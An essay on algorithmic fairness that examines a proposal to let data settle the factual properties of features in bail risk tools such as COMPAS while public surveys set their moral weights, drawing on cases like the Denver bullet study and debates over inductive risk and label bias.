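# Using public surveys to set the moral weights in algorithmic fairness while data settle the facts

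## The proposal and the background it needs

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to use computer predictions to make decisions about people. Banks use such predictions to choose borrowers, and courts use them to decide whom to release before trial. One question in the field is which information an algorithm may fairly use. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed to answer it with data and public surveys. The data would settle the facts about a piece of information, such as whether it affects the outcome that the algorithm predicts, and the surveys would settle how much those facts count morally.

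Their example was bail. Some US defendants have to answer a long questionnaire that includes the question "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" In Livingston County's *Interview Questions*, a copy printed in 2024, the possible answers are none, few, half and most. A computer program turns answers like these into an estimate of risk, which a judge can consider when deciding whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

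People disagree about whether that is fair. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 196 online workers in the United States about using the criminal history of a defendant's family and friends, 67% called it unfair, 26% called it fair and the rest were neutral. Someone who believes that people pick up crime from their friends may find using this history reasonable, while someone who believes that arrests mostly reflect where the police patrol may not. These two people could share the same moral principles and disagree only about the facts, in which case better evidence might bring them together.

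### Risk prediction and COMPAS

To build a risk tool, developers study past defendants whose later conduct is known and look for characteristics that were associated with a new arrest or a missed court date. They then score new defendants on those characteristics. Each piece of information the algorithm takes in is called a *feature*. According to Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, the most important considerations for bail are the danger the defendant seems to pose to the community and the likelihood that the defendant will return to court.

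Most of this research uses COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) as its example. Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells the tool, and US courts use it for decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The profile in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* lists 137 items on subjects including criminal history, family, friends, employment and personality. Blomberg and colleagues found that about a third of the information comes from official records, a third from the defendant's written answers and a third from a scripted interview.

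COMPAS produces several scores, and its pretrial score shows how they work. As Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) sets out, it is a weighted sum of eight features:

raw score = a + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₈x₈

Each x is the defendant's value on one feature, such as the number of missed court dates. Each c is the weight of that feature, and a is a constant. The developers fitted the weights to the records of 2,831 people charged with felonies in Kent County, Michigan, so that higher scores were associated with missed hearings and new felony arrests. The software converts the raw score to a scale from 1 to 10 and then to "low", "medium" or "high". A high score places a defendant in a group that has had more missed hearings and new felony arrests on average. Northpointe (2011) warned users in its guide that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.

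The weights in this sum reflect only how much each feature helps predict what defendants do, so a feature with a large weight may still be unfair to use.

Friends' arrests are not among the eight features of the 2019 pretrial score, but Northpointe's guide names "criminal associates" as one of the main factors in another COMPAS score, the one for general reoffending. Survey respondents read that the bail program considered friends' arrests, so they were judging a simplified picture of the tool.

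Such tools are common. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a project that tracks them, found at least one pretrial tool in use in all but four US states in the fall of 2021. Prisons use risk prediction too. Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that on 1 December 2026 the state would start testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels. Officials expected it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but did not explain in their announcement how they arrived at that figure.

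### Fair outcomes and fair processes

Most research on algorithmic fairness looks at results. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation published by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the COMPAS tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But COMPAS did well by another standard, since black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains.

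Both findings can be true at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool labels 80% of the reoffenders in each group "high risk", and the label is right 80% of the time in each group. It then flags 40 reoffenders and 10 others in group A, and 16 reoffenders and 4 others in group B. So the tool wrongly flags 20% of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend, but only 5% of the 80 in group B. Computer scientists have proved that if groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can make both its scores equally reliable and its error rates equal across groups.

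These standards all concern *outcome fairness*, meaning how fairly decisions or errors are distributed across groups. As *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) puts it, they cover "only *what* a model predicts, not *how* it arrives at that prediction". A tool could have the same error rates for every group and still rate a defendant worse because of who his friends are.

*Process fairness* is the fairness of how a decision is made, an idea much older than machine learning. People accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they believe the procedure was fair, a finding that *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces through studies of law, medicine and economic life. In a courtroom, a fair process includes the chance to be heard. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues gave the term the narrower meaning relevant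 here, which is whether the features used in an algorithm's prediction are fair ones to use. They objected that existing methods judged the process by its outcomes. In their survey, a strong majority accepted the use of an offender's criminal history and rejected the use of the family's.

### Prescribing fairness and describing opinions about it

There are two ways to decide which features are fair to use. The *normative*, or prescriptive, way starts from a principle about how people ought to decide. The principle usually comes from anti-discrimination law, which restricts the use of sensitive features such as race and gender. COMPAS has no questions about race or gender, so a rule that bans only sensitive features would allow its whole questionnaire. The rule would also allow a defendant's taste in ice cream, an example Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues give in *Understanding and Accounting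 for Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, alongside the father's criminal history and the defendant's education.

The *descriptive* way is to ask people what they think is fair and try to explain their answers. Researchers still do this. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), for instance, asked participants how fair they found various hiring and bail algorithms and whether they supported using them.

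A descriptive study produces facts about opinion. The finding that 67% of a sample object to counting friends' arrests does not show that counting them is wrong. The two-step proposal has to go further than description, because it would use survey findings about people's moral reasoning to decide which features an algorithm may use.

### The two steps

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues came to the proposal through a pattern in their bail survey: respondents disagreed a good deal about the facts of each feature, but most of them seemed to reason from those facts to a verdict in a similar way. The authors therefore suggested that a feature's properties "might be objectively determined from extensive data", while the moral reasoning "might be consistently determined using input from people". In symbols:

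verdict = g(p₁, p₂, …, p₈)

- *verdict* is the answer to one question: is it fair to use this feature for this decision? The decision matters, since a feature can be relevant to bail and irrelevant to a loan.
- *p₁* to *p₈* are numbers that express how far the feature has each of eight properties. In the survey they were property ratings, respondents' own estimates on a scale from 1 to 7. Under the proposal they would come from data. This is the *factual step*.
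- *g* is the rule that turns the eight numbers into a verdict. Under the proposal it would come from a survey. This is the *moral step*.

The simplest rule is another weighted sum. It multiplies each property by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the feature as fair if the total is above some threshold. These weights are the *moral weights*. They have the same mathematical form as the weights inside COMPAS, but they express how much a property counts for or against fairness.

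A made-up rule might have only two properties, with a weight of +1 for relevance and −1 for causing a vicious cycle, and count any total above zero as "fair". One respondent rates friends' arrests 6 for relevance and 3 for the vicious cycle, which gives +3 and a verdict of fair. A second respondent uses the same rule but rates them 3 and 6, gets −3, and calls the feature unfair. If data showed that the right values were 5 and 4, both would have to accept a total of +1 and a verdict of fair. A third respondent, who gives the vicious cycle a weight of −3, would accept the same facts but get 5 − 12 = −7, and no further data on friends' arrests would resolve that disagreement. The proposal works best if few people are like the third respondent.

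Grgić-Hlača and colleagues drew the eight properties from law, philosophy and social science, and illustrated each with a question from COMPAS. They call the properties "latent", meaning that they lie behind people's judgments whether or not anyone mentions them.

| Property | What it means | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Someone can assess the feature dependably | Asking whether "a hungry person has a right to steal" may be a poor test of criminal attitudes | Law of evidence: courts admit only evidence that they can assess reliably |
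| Relevance | The feature bears on this decision | High-school grades may have little to do with bail | Law of evidence: evidence must be relevant to the case |
| Privacy | The information is private | Use of heroin or cocaine as a juvenile | Law of evidence: courts exclude the results of illegal searches and wiretaps |
| Volitionality | A person can change the feature by choice | Nobody chooses whether a parent has been arrested | Luck egalitarianism, the view that people should answer for their choices and not for their unchosen circumstances |
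| Causes the outcome | The feature makes a breach of bail more or less likely | The current charge, if it affects what the defendant does next | Research on causal reasoning in fair machine learning |
| Causes a vicious cycle | Using the feature feeds the problem that it measures | Longer sentences for people with convicted friends leave more people with convicted friends | Research on cycles of crime and poverty |
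| Causes disparity in outcomes | Using the feature harms groups that the law protects | Crime in the defendant's neighbourhood | Discrimination law: the doctrine of disparate impact, which looks at effects on groups |
| Caused by membership of a protected group | Race, gender or a similar trait helps to produce the feature | Friends' arrests, if police arrest some groups more often | Discrimination law and economics: indirect discrimination, which works through features tied to group membership |

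Only the last two properties are directly about discrimination. The authors did not consider the list complete, though fewer than 3% of respondents in a pilot survey gave a reason that was not on it.

In a companion paper, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues used data only to determine a feature's effect on the algorithm's results. They thought that people judge this effect badly but understand a feature's volitionality, reliability, privacy and relevance fairly well. The two-step proposal is more ambitious because it would measure those properties from data.

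The proposal was also only a suggestion. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues wrote that "there is hope" of settling the moral reasoning through surveys, and they added "if possible" when they mentioned objective data on the properties. Every property value in their bail study came from respondents. Nobody measured one independently, fed it into the rule and used the result to change a real tool. The researchers also did not claim that the shared way of reasoning was "objectively true". They expected it to depend on a society's norms and thought that people in other countries might reason differently.

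The paper contains no procedure for putting the idea into practice, but the formula implies one with five steps:

1. **Measure.** Establish from data how far each feature has each property. For friends' arrests, this means finding out, among other things, whether the answers are accurate and whether having such friends makes a breach of bail more likely.
2. **Ask.** Survey the public about whether features are fair to use, and collect the property ratings that go with those judgments.
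3. **Estimate.** Work out from the answers how much weight each property carries.
4. **Combine.** Where people's weights or verdicts still differ, choose a rule for turning them into one decision about each feature.
5. **Build.** Train the predictor on the features that pass, and check how much accuracy it loses without the others.

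## Why separate facts from moral weights, and whether it can be done

People divided policy questions into factual and moral parts long before anyone applied the idea to algorithms. A well-known early case, from the 1970s, concerned which bullets the Denver police should use.

### The Denver bullet study

In 1974 the Denver police decided to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which they thought did too little to stop a wounded person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, claiming it would flatten on impact, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, among others, objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which caused worse injuries. Public hearings followed, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

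According to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018), the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his co-author Adelman, who published their study in *Science* in 1976, thought that policy makers and ballistics experts had ended up doing each other's jobs. Policy makers were arguing about ballistics, which they were not qualified to do, and ballistics experts were making policy, which they did badly. Everyone argued for or against particular bullets, so it was hard to tell whether they disagreed about what a bullet did or about what a police bullet ought to do.

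Hammond and Adelman first found out that the policy makers cared about how well a bullet stopped people, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each of these criteria. Hammond and Adelman weighted the three criteria equally and combined the weights with the ratings. They found a bullet that stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it, and the police put it into use.

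This has the same form as the proposal for algorithms, with bullets in place of features and expert ratings in place of data. But it was an easier case than bail because the new bullet was better than the old one on all three dimensions, so any positive weights would have favoured the switch. The weights mattered only for choosing among bullets with different strengths. In bail, a feature such as friends' arrests may improve predictions but also contribute to a vicious cycle, in which case the verdict on using it depends on the weights.

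Equal weights are also a moral choice, and they are less neutral than they seem. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so giving each a full weight comes close to counting the same physical difference twice.

### Who is competent to judge what

Adelman later concluded that policy makers should make the value judgments and technical experts the factual ones. The two-step proposal divides the work similarly, but uses data in place of the experts and the public in place of the policy makers. It uses data for the factual half because people are often poor judges of what a piece of information is worth.

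One of Hammond's students, Todd, tested this in 1954 by asking ten clinicians to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from their answers to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' IQ scores was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some clinicians relied on useless cues, and others ignored cues that worked. Data can show which cues carry information, but a formula cannot predict well from weak ones. A statistical equation built from the four most valid cues reached only 0.479, barely better than the clinicians. Better information helped much more, raising the clinicians' median to 0.64 when they could also read what the patients had said.

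Judgments about fairness may have a similar weakness. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) suggest that people judge an algorithm mainly against their own "mental model" of how it works and which features it uses. People often build these models from superficial cues, so the models may be incomplete or wrong. For example, a respondent who thinks that judges must obey a COMPAS score may object to a feature that she would accept if she thought the score was only advisory. Lindermayr and colleagues have not yet tested their hypothesis, and their next step is to work out how to capture these mental models.

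If they are right, there is good reason to take the public's factual beliefs out of the verdict. But doing so could make a system seem unfair to the people subject to it, and Lindermayr and colleagues think a fair system must seem fair to those people as well as pass formal checks. Few people might hold a verdict that combines the public's moral weights with facts from data, because they do not believe those facts.

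The moral half excludes data because data cannot settle moral questions. Even if court records show that defendants with arrested friends miss more hearings, they don't establish whether it is right to hold this against a defendant. This is David Hume's principle that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". The philosopher Douglas accepts the principle in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, even though she argues that scientists cannot keep values out of their work. Hume's principle implies that moral weights must come from somewhere other than data, but not that they should come from the public.

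### Whether better facts would bring agreement

Separating facts from moral weights could also reduce disagreement, if Grgić-Hlača and colleagues are right that people differ more over the facts than in their moral reasoning.

But people's values can affect which evidence they believe. Kahan and Braman, writing in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, noted that Americans disagree about the facts of gun control, the death penalty and environmental law along racial, religious, regional and ideological lines. These divisions remain after controlling for education and appear even among experts in the relevant research methods. Kahan and Braman think people tend to credit evidence that fits their cultural values and dismiss evidence that does not. In the case of bail, someone who distrusts the police might doubt any study that found that having friends who had been arrested was a warning sign. Her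 rating of the feature's relevance would then partly reflect her values.

Others think this goes too far. *Fact-free gun policy?*, a reply to Kahan and Braman's work on guns, points out that the variables in their analysis explained only 8% of the variation in attitudes to gun control. Facts could account for some of the rest, but so could other values or noise. The reply also repeats the analysis for smoking and condom use to show that this kind of analysis cannot reveal how much facts matter. *Modeling Facts, Culture, and Cognition in the Gun Debate* (2005) supports the cultural explanation, but predicts that people of different cultures would quickly converge on the evidence if someone framed gun policies to suit all their worldviews. For bail, this would mean that the presentation of the evidence matters as well as its quality.

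People can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with either facts or values. Dhami and Mumpower describe a typical experiment from Hammond's research programme, in which pairs of people began with different rules for judging the same problems. They judged each problem alone, discussed any difference until they reached a joint answer, reconsidered privately, and then saw the correct solution. Over time their rules became more alike, but they kept disagreeing, more because they applied the new rules inconsistently than because their rules differed. This is one reason to write the moral step down as a formula, since a formula always gives the same verdict for the same facts.

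People with different moral weights can also agree by accident. Suppose one person cares only about relevance and another only about reliability. As long as the relevant features are also the reliable ones, the two will give the same verdicts. They will discover their difference only when they judge a feature that is relevant but unreliable, or reliable but irrelevant.

The two-step proposal does not require people to agree about the facts, because the data go straight into the rule. But anyone who rejects the data has little reason to accept the rule's verdict.

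### Tracing a disputed decision

A written rule can help people find out what they disagree about. The invented rule from earlier, for example, subtracts a feature's score for the vicious cycle from its score for relevance, and friends' arrests passed by 5 to 4.

A defence lawyer who objects could challenge the estimates. The verdict would change if the feature's relevance were really below 4, or if its score for the vicious cycle were above 5, but she would need better research to show either. She could also accept the estimates and challenge the weights, because the total would fall below zero if the vicious cycle counted for more than 1.25 times as much as relevance. She would then need to show that the survey got the public's views wrong, or that those views should not decide the matter. If a panel had simply declared the feature fair, she would not know which argument to make.

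Hammond and Brehmer built a computer program called POLICY that let people set out their rules, compare them and see how changing a rule affected their disagreement. Dhami and Mumpower report that this kind of feedback helped people reduce conflict faster. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, a 1992 article in *Psychological Science*, argues that when people make policy without explicit methods for dealing with scientific uncertainty, they fail to separate "truth" from "justice", and so waste knowledge and argue needlessly.

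All this depends on the moral choices being in the weights. If a researcher made a moral choice while estimating relevance at 5, the lawyer will see the 5 as only a measurement.

### The economists' argument for leaving predictions alone

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) give a mathematical reason for keeping moral preferences out of predictions. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, they respond to efforts to make algorithms fair by "blinding" them to race. They argue that a preference for fairness should change how decision-makers use predictions, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups, but should not change the estimator, the method that produces the predictions.

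Their example was college admissions, and some made-up numbers show the reasoning. A college has four places. It cares about how many of its students graduate and about how many come from a disadvantaged group, B. An accurate algorithm predicts each applicant's chance of graduating:

| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
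| Group B | 75% | 65% | 55% | 45% |

If the college cared only about graduation, it would admit the applicants at 90%, 80%, 75% and 70%, and could expect 3.15 graduates. If it also wanted two students from each group, it would admit the applicant at 65% instead of the one at 70%, and could expect 3.10. It could do this without changing the predictions, by setting the cut-off at 80% for group A and 65% for group B.

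In general, however many students the college wants from a group, it does best by taking those with the highest chances of graduating. So it always wants the most accurate predictions, and its moral preferences determine only how many students to take from each group. If worse predictions led it to admit the 55% applicant from group B instead of the 65% one, it would expect fewer graduates (3.00) with no gain in equality.

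Information about race can make an algorithm's predictions more accurate. The same test score may mean different things depending on whether a student had coaching. If coaching is more common in one racial group, an algorithm that does not use race has to treat the scores alike and may rank applicants within a group wrongly. Kleinberg and colleagues showed with an empirical example that including race can increase both equity and efficiency.

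The argument assumes that the college cares only about results, meaning who gets in and how well they do. People who care about process fairness may accept worse predictions to avoid using information they think should not count.

This argument supports only part of the two-step proposal. It is a good reason to measure things accurately before bringing in values, but the proposal then uses the moral weights to decide which features the predictor may use, which Kleinberg and colleagues advise against. A court that followed their advice would let the algorithm use friends' arrests and deal with unfairness later, by changing the level of risk at which it detains people. That would not satisfy someone who thinks a defendant should not answer for his friends at all, because two defendants who differed only in their friends would still get different scores.

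The college must also be free to use different cut-offs for different groups. Where the law forbids this, a college that wants more students from group B may have to change the predictor. This constraint applies in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023.

The algorithm also has to predict the right thing. In an abstract that appears in the blog post *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel and colleagues are sympathetic to using accurate risk estimates but warn that developers will entrench biases in the data unless they define and measure the target carefully. Bail algorithms often learn from arrests. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, an algorithm could predict arrests perfectly and still give a distorted picture of crime. Choosing a target also involves values, since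 someone has to decide whether to predict missed hearings, all new arrests or only violent crime. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) observes that people often treat choices like these as outside the scope of the model, although they materially affect how fair it is in practice.

### How much evidence is enough

Douglas's objection applies even when everyone agrees on what to measure. Evidence is rarely complete, so researchers have to decide when they have enough to accept a claim. She argues that this decision should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having because missing a real one is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Philosophers call this the problem of *inductive risk*, and Richard Rudner set out a version of the argument in 1953.

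Suppose that researchers want to know whether having arrested friends makes a breach of bail more likely, and that the evidence gives this claim a probability *q* of being true. Accepting a false claim has a cost *A*: courts may detain people because of friends who had no effect on them. Rejecting a true claim has a cost *R*: courts may release people whose risk they could have foreseen. The expected cost of accepting the claim is (1 − *q*) × *A*, and the expected cost of rejecting it is *q* × *R*. Accepting is the better choice when

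*q* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose two teams have the same data and agree that *q* is 0.8. The first thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. The second thinks that wrongly accepting the claim is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

| | Cost of wrongly accepting | Cost of wrongly rejecting | Expected cost if they accept | Expected cost if they reject | Probability needed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
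| First team | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Above 0.5 | Accept |
| Second team | 9 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | Above 0.9 | Reject |

The first team would report that friends' arrests have the property "causes the outcome", and the second that they do not. Both teams would think they had done only the factual step.

Douglas gives an example from toxicology. In a 1978 study, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years, kept a fourth group as a control, and then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of scientists re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Counting too few tumours would make dioxin look safer than it was and lead to weak regulation, while counting too many would lead to needless regulation. Maine weakened its water standards after a re-examination sponsored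 by industry. The scientists could not avoid the problem by reporting only raw data, because they had to judge whether each slide showed a tumour to get those data.

One reply is that researchers should report the probability, 0.8, and let someone else decide what to do about it. This would suit the two-step proposal, because its properties are numbers on a scale, not yes-or-no answers. The public could then judge how bad each mistake would be as part of the moral step.

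Douglas has two answers. The first is that, in practice, researchers often cannot calculate how much an early choice affects their final result. Epidemiologists, for example, use death certificates to find out what people died of, but for rare diseases nobody has a good estimate of how often the certificates are wrong. The second, which comes from Rudner, is that the figure of 0.8 is itself an estimate that could be wrong, and someone has to decide whether it is good enough to report. That decision also depends on how bad a mistake would be, so reporting the figure still requires a value judgment.

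Rudner's argument shows that no estimate is free of value judgments, but not that those judgments always matter much. If the true probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.85, neither team in the example would change its conclusion. The practical problem seems more serious to me than the regress alone would suggest, because a hidden error in arrest records could be large enough to change a verdict.

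In *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005), Douglas argues that the values inside technical analyses should reflect the public's values, and that citizens should therefore have a say in how experts carry out those analyses. She does not conclude that facts and values are the same thing, or that scientists may believe what they like. Her argument suggests adding a question to the survey in the two-step proposal. As well as asking how much each property counts, researchers could ask which mistakes about a property would be worse, and by how much.

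### Words that describe and judge at once

The names of the properties pose another difficulty because, as Dupré points out in *Fact and Value*, many ordinary words both describe and judge. A nursery worker who tells parents that their son is "a violent little boy" is describing what he does and also criticising him, and perhaps them.

Dupré doubts that a psychologist could remove the criticism from the word "violent" by defining a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour. The definition would make "Sam is violent" a plain statement of fact, but people want to know about violence because they want to do something about it. A score is of little use to them until someone tells them whether it is high or low, or good or bad, and the definition is useful only if it captures what worried people in the first place. Dupré accepts that much of physics may be free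 of values, but he thinks this is because most of physics does not matter to us in the way that violence does.

Several of the eight properties in the bail study mix factual and moral questions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked respondents whether information was "relevant for making this decision", which could mean that it would improve the prediction or that it ought to play a part. "Private" could mean that few people know something or that others have no right to know it. Calling a feature "volitional" requires deciding how hard a choice can be before it no longer counts as a choice. For example, someone who grew up on a street where most people have been in trouble with the police could in principle find other friends, but doing so may be hard.

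This affects the weights as well as the measurements. If respondents call a feature relevant because they already think it fair to use, relevance will seem to have a large moral weight, but the survey will only have measured their approval twice. If researchers then replace the relevance ratings with a measure of predictive accuracy, they will apply the weight to something respondents were not rating.

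Dupré concludes that there is no sharp line between fact and value in the matters people care about. The words people use may mix the two without ruling out the two-step proposal. Two people can accept the same count of Sam's aggressive acts and still disagree about whether he needs help. Likewise, researchers could avoid the word "relevant" and ask the public about a stated measurement, such as "using this information makes the predictions correct for 2 more defendants in every 100". The public would then be weighing the same thing the data measure. But someone still has to choose the measurement, and a poor choice could leave out what people cared about.

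### Separating by degree

Governments have tried to separate facts from values before. In 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences set out a model that assigned facts to "risk assessment" and values to "risk management". Catron, summarising a debate about environmental risk, reports Scott Baker's objection that every step of the assessment relies on "best professional judgment", which is partly subjective. Cost-benefit analysis has the same problem. In The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments*, Adam Finkel discusses 65 decisions in cost-benefit analysis that depend on values, and explains how analysts most commonly make each one. Brian Mannix, writing on the other side, sees cost-benefit analysis as a largely objective way to identify the public's values.

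A complete separation may not be necessary. Mazur, Marino and Becker argue in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* that it is enough to remove the blatant value judgments from statements of fact. Values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can stay.

Mazur tried this in a bitter dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Marino and Becker were the main scientific critics of the lines, and four other experts had argued that the lines were safe. The two sides had almost no direct contact for three years. Mazur acted as a referee and passed written statements between them. At first, Marino and Becker claimed that the lines' electric and magnetic fields "can cause biological effects" and that nobody could show such effects to be harmless. Most of their opponents replied that these claims were vague and impossible to test.

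Marino and Becker then wrote a more specific list. They now claimed that people who lived with the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from other people in growth, stress, bodily functions and behaviour, and they named indicators for each. Two of the four opponents found this specific enough to disagree with, and did. A third still found it almost impossible to judge but suggested improvements, and the fourth did not comment. The exchange also revealed that one opponent had never held the view Marino and Becker had attributed to him.

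The same approach would help with bail. "Friends' arrests are relevant" is as vague as the first list. Researchers can test the more specific claim that defendants with at least one arrested friend miss more hearings within six months than otherwise similar defendants.

Researchers cannot rely on Mazur's exception for shared values when they weigh detaining a harmless person against releasing a dangerous one, because defendants and victims of crime may disagree about which is worse. His exercise also did not end the conflict. The experts who thought the lines were safe refused to debate the list, partly because they feared a debate would give their critics credibility. Mazur thought settling the facts was still worthwhile, mainly for members of the public who had not yet taken a side.

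In a practical version of the two-step proposal, researchers would therefore write down each choice they make in the factual step and check whether a different reasonable choice would change the verdict. Suppose friends' arrests score 5 for relevance, and score 4 for the vicious cycle if researchers count only longer detention but 5.5 if they also count lost jobs. Under the invented rule, the total is +1 with the narrower definition and −0.5 with the broader one. Because the definition decides the verdict, the public should have a say in the definition. A defendant's own missed court dates might score 6 for relevance and either 2 or 3.5 for the vicious cycle. They pass under both definitions, so researchers can choose either.

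In this form, the division of labour still works, and people can still trace a dispute to an estimate or a weight. The claim that data could determine a feature's properties "objectively" is reasonable for some questions, such as whether a feature improves predictions of missed hearings, once people have agreed that missed hearings are what matters. It is much less reasonable for privacy or volitionality, where a researcher has to make a moral choice before measuring anything.

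## Establishing a feature's properties from data

Court files do not contain the eight numbers that the factual step needs for each feature. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a distinction from the social sciences that helps here. A *construct* is the idea a researcher wants to measure, such as a person's risk of reoffending. An *operationalisation* is what the researcher records in its place, such as a new arrest. Jacobs and Wallach trace many algorithmic harms to mismatches between the two. To find a mismatch, they ask whether a measurement is reliable (repeating it gives the same result) and valid (it captures the intended construct).

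### Reliability

Researchers can measure reliability by asking the same question twice. If 200 defendants answer the question about friends' arrests on Monday and again on Friday, few will have changed friends in between, so most of the differences in their answers will be due to the question. Jacobs and Wallach describe an unreliable measure, a model for scoring teachers that gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

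When an interviewer scores the answer, a second interviewer should reach the same score. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment* warns that a tool may perform worse if staff administer it inconsistently. Simple agreement can be misleading, though. Suppose two interviewers each label 10% of defendants "antisocial" and agree on 82 defendants out of 100. Two people who handed out the labels at random would agree just as often, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

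κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives 0 for the two interviewers. If each had used the label for half the defendants, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 82% agreement would give 0.64.

Someone still has to decide how high kappa should be. Consistent answers can also be false, because a defendant who hides his friends' arrests in one interview will probably hide them in the next. Such errors can differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that men overstate their height on dating websites more often than women do, and by larger amounts. Researchers would therefore need to check some answers against official records, separately for each group.

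### Relevance

The obvious measure of relevance is how much a feature improves predictions, but the improvement depends on what the model already contains. In this invented example, researchers add friends' arrests to four different models of missed hearings:

| Features already in the model | Correct without friends' arrests | Correct with friends' arrests | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
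| Age | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| Prior arrests | 63% | 64.5% | 1.5 points |
| Age and prior arrests | 67% | 67.5% | 0.5 points |

The gain shrinks because people with long records also tend to have friends with records, so the model already has most of the information. Something similar happens with real data. Coston (2026) notes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that models of reoffending with only age and prior offences do about as well as more complex ones, so many of the other items in the COMPAS questionnaire could look irrelevant if researchers added them last.

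One response is to average the gain over every order in which researchers could add the features, which gives 2.75 points here. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) uses this kind of average, called a Shapley value, to score each feature's effect on both accuracy and discrimination. The average reasonably summarizes how much information a feature carries, but a court that already uses age and prior arrests would gain only half a point, and it has to weigh that half point against any unfairness. When measuring a feature's gain, researchers could sensibly start with the features that almost everyone accepts. In the bail survey, at least 94% of the online workers called current charges and the defendant's own criminal history fair to use.

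Researchers also need a threshold for deciding whether a gain is real. Suppose they test the last two models on 1,000 defendants and the models disagree on 65 of them. The model with friends' arrests is right on 35 of those and the other on 30. This half-point gain could be luck, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 8 defendants. With 100,000 defendants and the same proportions, the difference would be 500, and chance would typically produce a difference of only about 80. The gain would then be real, but it would still be only one more correct prediction for every 200 defendants, and researchers cannot use statistics to decide whether that is enough to matter.

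All these figures would come from defendants whom judges released, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have missed a hearing. Coston points out that the COMPAS data also lack outcomes for detained defendants, although courts use the tool on all defendants.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

A feature can improve predictions of the recorded outcome while worsening predictions of the real one. COMPAS defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Jacobs and Wallach observe that this definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Researchers call this mismatch between the recorded outcome and the one that matters *label bias*.

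Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show how this can reverse a conclusion about whether a feature is relevant. In an invented example, two people have three past arrests each, and one lives in a heavily policed area while the other lives in a lightly policed one. The example assumes that where people live has no effect on how much crime they commit, that the average person in the data commits six offences per period, and that half of anyone's difference from that average carries over to the next period.

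| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Share of offences that lead to arrest | 60% | 30% |
| Past offences | 5 | 10 |
| Expected future offences | 5.5 | 8 |
| Expected future arrests | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The person from the heavily policed area will probably have more arrests but commit fewer crimes. A model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to give that person the higher score. If the court cares about crime, that person should get the lower score.

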